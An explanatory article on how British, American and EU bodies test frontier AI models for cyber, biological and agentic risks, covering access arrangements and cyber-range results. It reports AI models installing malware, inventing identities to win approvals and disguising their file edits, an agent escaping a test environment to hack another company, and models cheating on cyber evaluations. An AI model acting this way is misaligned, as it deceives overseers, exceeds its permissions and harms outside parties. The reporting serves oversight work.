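# Government evaluation of AI models as a way to reduce cyber, biological and other AI threats

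## What government evaluation is and which bodies do it

Government evaluation is the testing of an AI model by a public body, or under its direction, to inform decisions about risk. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Britain opened the first state institute for this work in November 2023. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and others followed, and British and American testers now get access to some models before public release. They mainly test whether a model could help people carry out cyber attacks or make biological or chemical weapons. They also test whether a model causes harm without being asked to. Concern about such harm grew in 2026 after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed rogue behaviour by AI agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools), as reported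 in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Garance Burke compares this work with car safety in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The US road safety agency crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards for manufacturers. AI models have an equivalent of the crash test, but results are published inconsistently, and neither Britain nor the United States has a general rule on what must follow a bad result.

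### Three kinds of test

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. Getting that performance takes separate work, called elicitation, such as improving the prompts, adding tools, training the model further or giving it more computing time. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the British institute's first year, describes several evaluation methods. In the least laborious, a model answers a set of questions and a second model marks the answers against an expert's marking scheme. Testers can also give the model tools and a task of many steps, or ask specialists to probe it in open conversation. The most laborious method is the human uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model, others attempt it with existing tools such as internet search, and the testers compare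 the results. Uplift is the added chance of success that a person gets from the model over the tools they already have. The best way to measure it is still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a first draft of guidance to public comment only in November 2026.

Few testers have time to use every method before a model launches. The AI Security Institute therefore planned to start with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including checking and reporting. Where the early results looked worrying, it would bring in specialists and run human studies, which can take several weeks. This plan works only if the automated tests flag the risks that need closer study, and the institute listed whether they do as an open question.

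A safeguard evaluation tests how well a model's protections stop people from misusing its abilities. These protections include the model's trained refusals, monitoring of users, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Capability and safeguard tests need different versions of the same model. Capability testers want the protections reduced or removed, and according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply the American testing centre with such models. Safeguard testers need the protections switched on so that they can try to defeat them. Developers can also build in protection during training. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on protein-design models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked,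 but further training by someone else could undo it.

Behaviour evaluation tests what a model does of its own accord when it has a task, some tools and room to act, including whether it stays within its permissions. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists questions such as how reliably systems behave as their makers intend, and how able they are to copy themselves or evade control. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes a test of Anthropic's Mythos model in the summer of 2026. The model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions and then rewrote files to look harmless. Nobody had told it to do any of this. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour.

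### The threat model as a chain

A score on any of these tests means little without a threat model, a stated account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. Suppose that a small criminal gang wants to lock a hospital's patient records and demand a ransom. The harm comes about only if a series of things all happen:

1. The gang has the intent, and settles on the hospital.
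2. It gets hold of a capable model, through an ordinary subscription, a stolen account or a download.
3. The model helps. It has the skill to find a way into the network, its safeguards do not stop it from sharing that skill, and the gang could not have done as well without it.
4. The hospital's own defences fail. Its staff have left a known flaw unrepaired, nobody notices the intruder, and the backups do not work.
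5. The records lock, and the hospital cancels operations.

Capability and safeguard tests mainly inform the third step. They can show that a model is good at finding software flaws and that its refusals fail under pressure, but not how many gangs want to attack hospitals or how many hospitals keep good backups. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that factors outside the AI system affect the risk and are hard to judge by testing the system alone. It also says that tests of the risk from novice attackers should use prompts a novice would write, perhaps taken from recordings of real novices at work. A model's performance varies greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area does not imply low scores in the others.

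Unauthorised behaviour by an AI agent can cause harm without a criminal. The chain starts when a company gives the agent a legitimate job and access to its systems. The agent then goes beyond what the job allows, the monitoring fails to detect it, and damage follows. The owner's controls on the agent are meant to prevent this harm, as the hospital's defences were in the other case.

### How a test comes to lower a risk

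Evaluating an AI model reduces risk only if someone acts on the result, because the test itself doesn't change the attackers or their targets. People can act on a result in four ways.

Evaluation reduces risk most directly when the developer fixes what testers find. For example, testers may report that a certain kind of prompt defeats the model's refusals, and the company then retrains the model or adds a classifier before launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. That is good evidence that testing finds weaknesses, but the effect on risk depends on how many of them the developers then fixed, and how well. Under the American agreements, fixes are explicitly optional, and NIST calls them "voluntary product improvements".

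The company or another part of government may also limit a model's release by delaying it, restricting it to selected customers or withdrawing the model. The testers usually can't do this themselves. The British institute, for example, neither approves nor bans models, as Eastern Eye notes. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, and treats this as different from the voluntary assessment of models. Test results can inform such an order, but they don't give the government the authority to issue it.

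Evaluation results can warn defenders even if nobody changes the model. The AI Security Institute compared the cyber skills of closed models, which their makers keep on their own servers, with those of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. For a hospital's security team, the gap is a rough estimate of the time between the first sign of a new attack skill and the day criminals can download a model that has it. The estimate helps only if the team hears of it and has the staff to respond. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, provides for a clearinghouse to share information about AI-related vulnerabilities and threats.

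The slowest way for evaluation to reduce risk is by informing standards and laws. People who have tested many models know which precautions fail and can shape rules accordingly. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) draws on three years of testing to propose practices that might later become formal standards, though it states that the institute does not seek to mandate them. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices from American agencies for handling agents that escape their controls during training or testing. These draw partly on the American centre's experience of running tests. Voluntary guidance reduces risk only to the extent that companies follow it.

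Testing competes for money and political attention with other tools, most of which act on the chain directly.

| Tool | What it does | Effect in the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Restrict who may use a model, in which version and for what | The gang cannot get the model, or gets a weaker one |
| Release approval | Makes a launch depend on a public authority's consent | Nobody outside the company gets the model until the authority agrees |
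| Reporting duties | Oblige companies to disclose models, tests, safety plans or incidents | Authorities and defenders learn of the danger sooner |
| Outside audits | Let independent reviewers check whether a company keeps to its safety plan | Safeguards are more likely to work as the company claims |
| Defences outside the model | Strengthen the target, for instance with software repairs and backups | The attack fails despite the model's help |
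| Liability | Makes a company pay for harm for which it is legally responsible | The developer has a financial reason to prevent misuse |

Testing can also show whether another way of reducing threats would work. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute examined whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools provides less protection than it seems to.

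### The public testing bodies

Rishi Sunak's government founded the British body as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Its declared aim was to measure the risks people feared, such as models aiding cyber attacks or resisting human control, rather than argue about them (AI Security Institute, *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*). On 14 February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute (AISI). The trade association techUK (2025) describes the change as a stronger focus on security risks, including those to national security, although AISI still studies how AI influences people's views and how society can become more resilient. It began in the government's science and technology department, but its official entry, *AI Security Institute*, now places it in the Cabinet Office. Its mission is to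 give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests models and researches remedies, but has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

The American counterpart has changed more. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The institute's early draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST, 2024), covered dangers such as a model helping someone develop a new biological weapon. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its announcement, which ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes, the Commerce Department criticized "censorship and regulations"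 under the guise of national security. By October 2026 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with an order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The centre kept testing models through both renamings, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its mandate as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also assesses adversaries' systems for hidden backdoors. Its job includes promoting the industry whose products it tests. It represents American interests against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome,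 and the five focus areas in a March presentation by NIST (2026) include the adoption of AI across the American economy and competition with China.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, handles most of the classified work. In 2023 it opened an AI Security Center, since renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA leads development of a classified benchmark that determines which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Its role overlaps with CAISSI's, because CAISSI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government can take part.

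The European AI Office is a regulator with the legal power to evaluate models. The European Commission set it up in 2024, as part of the Commission, to supervise the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, attached to a government agency for information technology. Singapore made an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute the same year. Both institutes work mainly on testing methods and guidance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies similar to AISI in ten other countries. Many of these bodies belong to an international network that governments agreed to form at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its members first met in San Francisco that November, and in December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and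 Science. The network has run joint tests so that members can compare methods, but it has no authority over developers.

### Why governments test when developers already do

The large developers test their own models for much the same dangers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that also evaluates models, counts twelve companies with published safety policies. The policies it studied use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger precautions. Governments therefore need some justification for funding a second round of tests.

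The best reason for governments to test AI models is probably their access to secret information. A realistic threat model for a biological attack or a strike on a power grid depends on what hostile groups are trying to do, what they already know and where they get stuck. Intelligence agencies hold some of that information and cannot freely share it with a software company. The AI Security Institute says that detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might take them. Government evaluators can use this information to design their tests, whereas a company without it may test thoroughly for the wrong threats.

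A developer that finds a dangerous ability late in development has to think about its launch date, investors and competitors. A public tester has nothing to sell, which affects what it chooses to look for as much as how candidly it reports the results. It may still not be fully independent, because a government can have its own reasons to want a domestic company to succeed. CAISI's mandate makes that interest explicit.

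Governments can also compare models across companies, while each company can only guess at what its rivals' unreleased models can do. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has assessed GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It can therefore run the same tests on several companies' models and see whether an alarming result is specific to one product or common across the field.

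These are reasons to have state testers check the companies' own work. However, the AI Security Institute (AISI) judged the science too young for independent testers to certify that a system is safe. The advantages of state testing also depend on getting access to the model in time, preferably before release and in a version without safeguards, and AISI and CAISI still need the developers' consent for that access.

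## How governments get models to test

A government gets an unreleased AI model either because the developer agrees or because the law requires it. Britain and the United States rely on voluntary arrangements with the large developers. In June 2026, an executive order added a second voluntary US review for models with strong cyber abilities. The European Union has had the legal power to demand access since 2 August 2026. These arrangements differ in who can refuse, how early testers get a model and which version they receive.

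### Voluntary agreements

The US AI Safety Institute made the first American agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under them, it would receive each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include the other frontier developers.

The institute's successor, CAISI, reduced the second problem in May 2026 by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and directives from the Commerce secretary, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. The new agreements cover joint research and testing before and after launch. Specialists from other agencies can take part through CAISI's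 TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security. The first problem remains. CAISI did not say which models it had tested or what the renegotiation had changed, according to *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul. OpenAI itself confirmed that it had handed over GPT-5.5 for national security testing before launch.

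Developers have some reasons to agree to government testing. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that CAISI's technical and national security expertise complements the company's own testing. A company also gains goodwill with the federal government, which buys its products and can make it harder for the company to do business.

AISI's agreements in Britain work in much the same way. The institute cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, so its access depends on staying useful to the companies. Because nearly all of those companies are American, access also depends on the American government not objecting.

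### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos had shown that they could find and exploit serious software flaws with little human help. The order asks for 30 days of government access to frontier models, and compliance is voluntary. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made government vetting mandatory, and a later one asked for 90 days of access. Trump called off a planned signing in May because he did not want to slow innovation.

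Section 3 of the order, in the official text that the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how the review works:

1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order gave them 60 days.
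2. **Designation.** A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, CISA and others.
3. **Access.** The developer can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before the company plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The government must accept conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
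4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose which organisations get the model early. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cyber security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, and the general public may get the model later. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October. Government testers could start at the beginning of September, and from October the banks and power companies could use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses before anyone else can use it to attack them. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access could help the hospital in the earlier example more than the testers' report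 would.

The order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum. AISI's automated tests take one to two weeks, so a full 30 days would leave time for specialists to follow up but would be barely long enough for a human study lasting several weeks. The Congressional Research Service says one possible gap in the system is that a review may be too short to identify the risks. It also notes that the order provides no new money for the work.

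The order's threshold is based only on cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it. CAISI's separate agreements cover biological and chemical dangers, so the government can still test such a model if its developer has signed one.

Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials who find something alarming would therefore need other legal authority to delay a launch. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), a law-firm commentary, suggests that participation may still prove close to mandatory in practice.

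### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The order left the detailed terms to a framework that officials would design with developers. They finished it by 3 August 2026, when a White House official told Reuters that the tests were ready. The official did not explain how the government would measure models or report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The next day officials presented the framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. The administration has not published the framework, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended briefings.

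Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the framework, which reportedly defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. It also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

Under the order's definition, the NSA could designate any model whose cyber abilities pass the threshold, whether or not the developer publishes its weights, while the reported framework covers only closed models. "National security risks" might include more than cyber abilities, but without a definition outsiders can't tell. Semafor's *View* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper software.

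The exclusion of open models may not last. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), in the Daily Signal, reported that officials told the companies they were considering adding open-weight models. It was also unclear after the briefing who the trusted partners were, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know whether foreign governments could qualify. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still found no public criteria for choosing the partners.

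At least one important model has gone through the process. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and that the review was "productive". His remark does not show what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything. Companies and officials do not have to publish results or even disclose that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

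Little more has emerged since. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. After the government released 132 pages in September, the AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that the framework had been only "very partly" revealed (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). In the autumn, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had then declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with the non-profit. A separate White House accord with six technology companies relies on auditors the companies hire. In December the signatories agreed to have those auditors in place by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

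### Legal power in the European Union

The European Commission does not need a developer's consent to test a model. Article 88 of the EU's AI Act gives it exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. Developers' duties under these rules began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
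|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information, including the technical records that a developer must keep |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code |
| 93 | Request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

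The fines make the other powers enforceable. A developer risks a fine if it refuses access for an evaluation, supplies misleading information or ignores a request to restrict its model. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A large developer could afford that once, but would struggle to justify the expense to shareholders just to keep testers out.

The AI Office can evaluate a model only if the documents supplied by its developer are insufficient to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or if the Office is investigating systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations (Article 51). A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by alerting the AI Office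 to a systemic risk.

When the question is compliance, the AI Office evaluates a model only after it has asked for documents and found them insufficient. Before it requests access to the model, the office may also hold a structured dialogue about the developer's internal tests and safeguards. Much of the practical effect may therefore come from developers that cooperate early to avoid a formal evaluation. The powers are only months old, and the strongest evidence of how well they work will come if a developer resists them.

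The Act also doesn't require the Commission's approval before a launch. Its duties apply to models that a developer places on the EU market, so a compulsory evaluation will often begin when people are already using the model. British and American testers have weaker rights but can get a model earlier. The Commission's advantage is that it can still intervene after launch and compel the developer to act on the findings.

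### What each level of access reveals

Government testers can get anything from an ordinary account with a model to a copy of the whole system. They might use this access to find out, for example, whether the model could help a criminal gang break into a hospital's network.

Government testers with an ordinary interface use the model as a customer would. If they ask for help with an attack and the model refuses, they learn that its safeguards withstand that request, but not whether the model could have carried out the attack.

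Testers can solve this problem by using a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This version tries to break into a simulated hospital network, and the testers see how far it gets. The result is closer to what the gang could achieve with a reliable jailbreak, which is a way of prompting the model so that its safeguards fail. The testers learn little from this about how hard such a jailbreak would be to find.

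Many models write out their working before they answer, and this reasoning trace can help testers find out why a model failed a test. It may show that the model chose a hopeless approach, that it had the right idea but a software tool broke, or that it suspected it was being tested. Developers often hide the full traces from customers, partly to stop competitors from copying their models, so testers have to ask for them. Even a full trace is not a complete record of how the model reached its answer.

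Testers who hold the weights (the model's parameters) can train the model further on hacking to see what a thief or hostile state could do with a stolen copy. They can examine its internal activity for signs that it detects when it is being tested. They can also run it on government computers cut off from the internet. This matters for classified work because questions sent to a company's servers may reveal what intelligence agencies know.

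Government testers can learn things from a developer's internal documents that they cannot learn by prompting the model. Training records can show whether the test questions were in the training data, which would inflate the model's score. The developer's own test results can help testers decide where to look first. Documents can also show whether the version being tested is the one the company will release, since developers keep changing models until shortly before launch.

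Deeper access exposes the developer to more risk. Model weights are among its most valuable property, and each extra copy could be stolen. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. Companies that join the American review may also face more probing questions about their training data and their models' design. A tester that relies on voluntary cooperation has to negotiate these issues with the developer. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act mentions source code but not weights, so the Commission would have to argue that "further appropriate technical means" covers them.

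### Models that governments cannot test before release

Developers can decline testing, so the American system relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", as a person familiar with the discussions said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This gives companies seeking federal contracts a strong incentive to cooperate, but the incentive is weak for a company in Beijing. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, advanced open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress might consider whether to require testing before release, and mentions one bill that would require it for certain models. The EU can fine a developer that refuses access, but only if the developer offers its model on the European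 market.

It is harder for governments to get models that a company uses only internally. The American access period is counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, so it has no start date if the company plans no such release. The company can volunteer a model still under development, but the order does not require it to. The EU's rules have a similar gap. According to the Act's preamble, a model used only for internal processes does not count as being on the market, provided that the company does not need it to supply a product or service and the model does not affect people's rights.

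This gap matters because a model can cause harm before anyone releases it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three companies during cyber security tests. A review just before release would be too late to prevent such harm if it happened earlier in development. Testers would need access during training, or at least before a company gives a new model tools and a network connection.

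Any government can test an open-weight model without asking permission once the developer has published the weights, as CAISI could with GLM-5.2. But by then, a fix in a later version does not change the copies that people have already downloaded. The EU's powers extend to open-weight models with systemic risk, but a recall would not remove copies from private computers either. Only a test before publication could inform the decision to publish, and the American framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models.

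### The dispute over British access

AISI had long received early access to American models, but that access came into doubt after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for a set of American organisations only. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He also said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

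Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American authorities had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The same article reports that earlier in the year the American government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

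The request, as reported, gave American testers priority but did not permanently exclude British ones. That may explain how AISI could test Astra despite the policy, if the American review of Astra came first. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a report on the Greek news site Enikos, mentions that Anthropic also said it was working with the American government to extend access to Mythos 5.1 to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible. Even so, a delay can remove most of the benefit of AISI's testing, because if the American review takes up the weeks before launch, AISI has little time to find weaknesses that the developer could still fix. British hospitals and banks also get their warning later than American ones.

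The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the American government had since changed its mind, and that developers could again share models with AISI before release without going against its wishes. Reuters relayed the report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately commented.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Indian Express noted that he did not list the others. Argon is a Google model, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement did not establish that AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or the newest OpenAI models. Narayan said he was very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models, and that a country relying on someone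 else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

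## How cyber tests work and what they have found

Government evaluators first have to decide which kind of attack they are worried about. A lone criminal who wants help with one piece of malicious software needs a much less capable model than a gang that wants a model to take over a hospital's network without human help. AISI has published the fullest record of such tests. It has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023 and has had to replace its tests with harder ones several times.

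### Building a test and scoring it

AISI began by adapting public "capture the flag" challenges, where a player exploits a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these challenges were unrealistic, too simple for advanced models, and poor at representing the monitoring a real attacker has to avoid. AISI therefore started to build cyber ranges based on its own analysis of the risks. Cyber ranges are simulated networks on which a model can attempt an attack without harming real systems.

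It kept the isolated tasks as well, because a large set of them shows which specific skills a model has. They cover areas such as cryptography, finding flaws in websites and working out what an unfamiliar program does. For AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute used 70 of its 96 tasks, which it grades by the experience a person would need:

| Level | Typical human experience | Tasks |
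|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cyber security | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in cyber security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

A model can do well on these tasks and still be unable to carry out an attack. To lock the hospital's records, it would have to steal login details, move from an office computer to the right server and recover whenever an approach failed, without losing track of the goal. "The Last Ones", one of AISI's ranges, tests this kind of persistence. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, and the model has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

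The testers then connect the model to a virtual computer loaded with standard security tools. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. When a long run produces more text than the model can take in at once, the software condenses the earlier record. AISI also disables some of the model's safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*.

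Each attempt has a budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per isolated task to compare new models with old ones, and up to 100 million on a range. The budget strongly affects the score. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do. AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability*, found that raising the budget also changes how fast the best models appear to improve. Attackers can probably afford the large budgets. A run of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and at list prices it would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

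Models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so AISI usually makes five attempts at an isolated task and ten on a cyber range. It can then report the average success rate or "pass@k", the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in *k* attempts. For example, if a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a task each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. The higher figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, while the 20 per cent matters more if the target would detect the first failure and shut the attacker out.

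A pass rate also doesn't show how the model passed. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that models with similar scores may differ in how disruptively they act, and that software bugs can distort scores. Testers therefore need to read the record of what the model did, especially because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

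On a range, testers can count completed attacks or the steps a model reached. Counting steps separates a model that fails at step 31 from one that fails at step 2, although the steps are not equally hard. The count also doesn't explain why a model failed. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled, and AISI could not tell from the step count whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost the ability to pursue a long plan.

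### The first completed ranges

In 2023, the best models could complete only isolated tasks at apprentice level, and none completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, an early model in Anthropic's Mythos line, succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

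Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It could not finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure is weak evidence of how skilled it is with industrial systems.

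In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the success rate on The Last Ones doubled, but finishing Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had done, is stronger evidence of improvement. It also shows how much test results can change between versions of the same model.

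OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, also in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI believes that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and in working independently. If so, developers can't keep a model from learning to hack just by leaving hacking out of its training, and testers need to check every strong general-purpose model. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability.

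### How fast the ability is growing

AISI measures the trend with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, counted in the time a human expert would take. It calculates this in four stages:

1. It gives each isolated task a human completion time. Experts worked through more than a third of the tasks against the clock, and AISI relies on expert estimates for the rest.
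2. It runs each model on all the tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens.
3. From the success rates, it estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.
4. It fits an exponential curve to the best models available at each date and reads off the doubling time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied annual growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold.

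Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tests had too few long tasks to give much evidence either way. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under the small budget cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The cap makes models comparable over time, but results under it understate what the newest ones can do.

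Leaving out any single model moves the estimate of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks imply 4.2 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024, after testing ten security professionals for comparison. The similar results give some confidence in the general pace. However, all three use human time to measure difficulty, and some tasks that are quick for humans are hard for models, while some slow ones are easy. None of the three shows how the growth carries over to networks that people are defending.

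### Zero Energy

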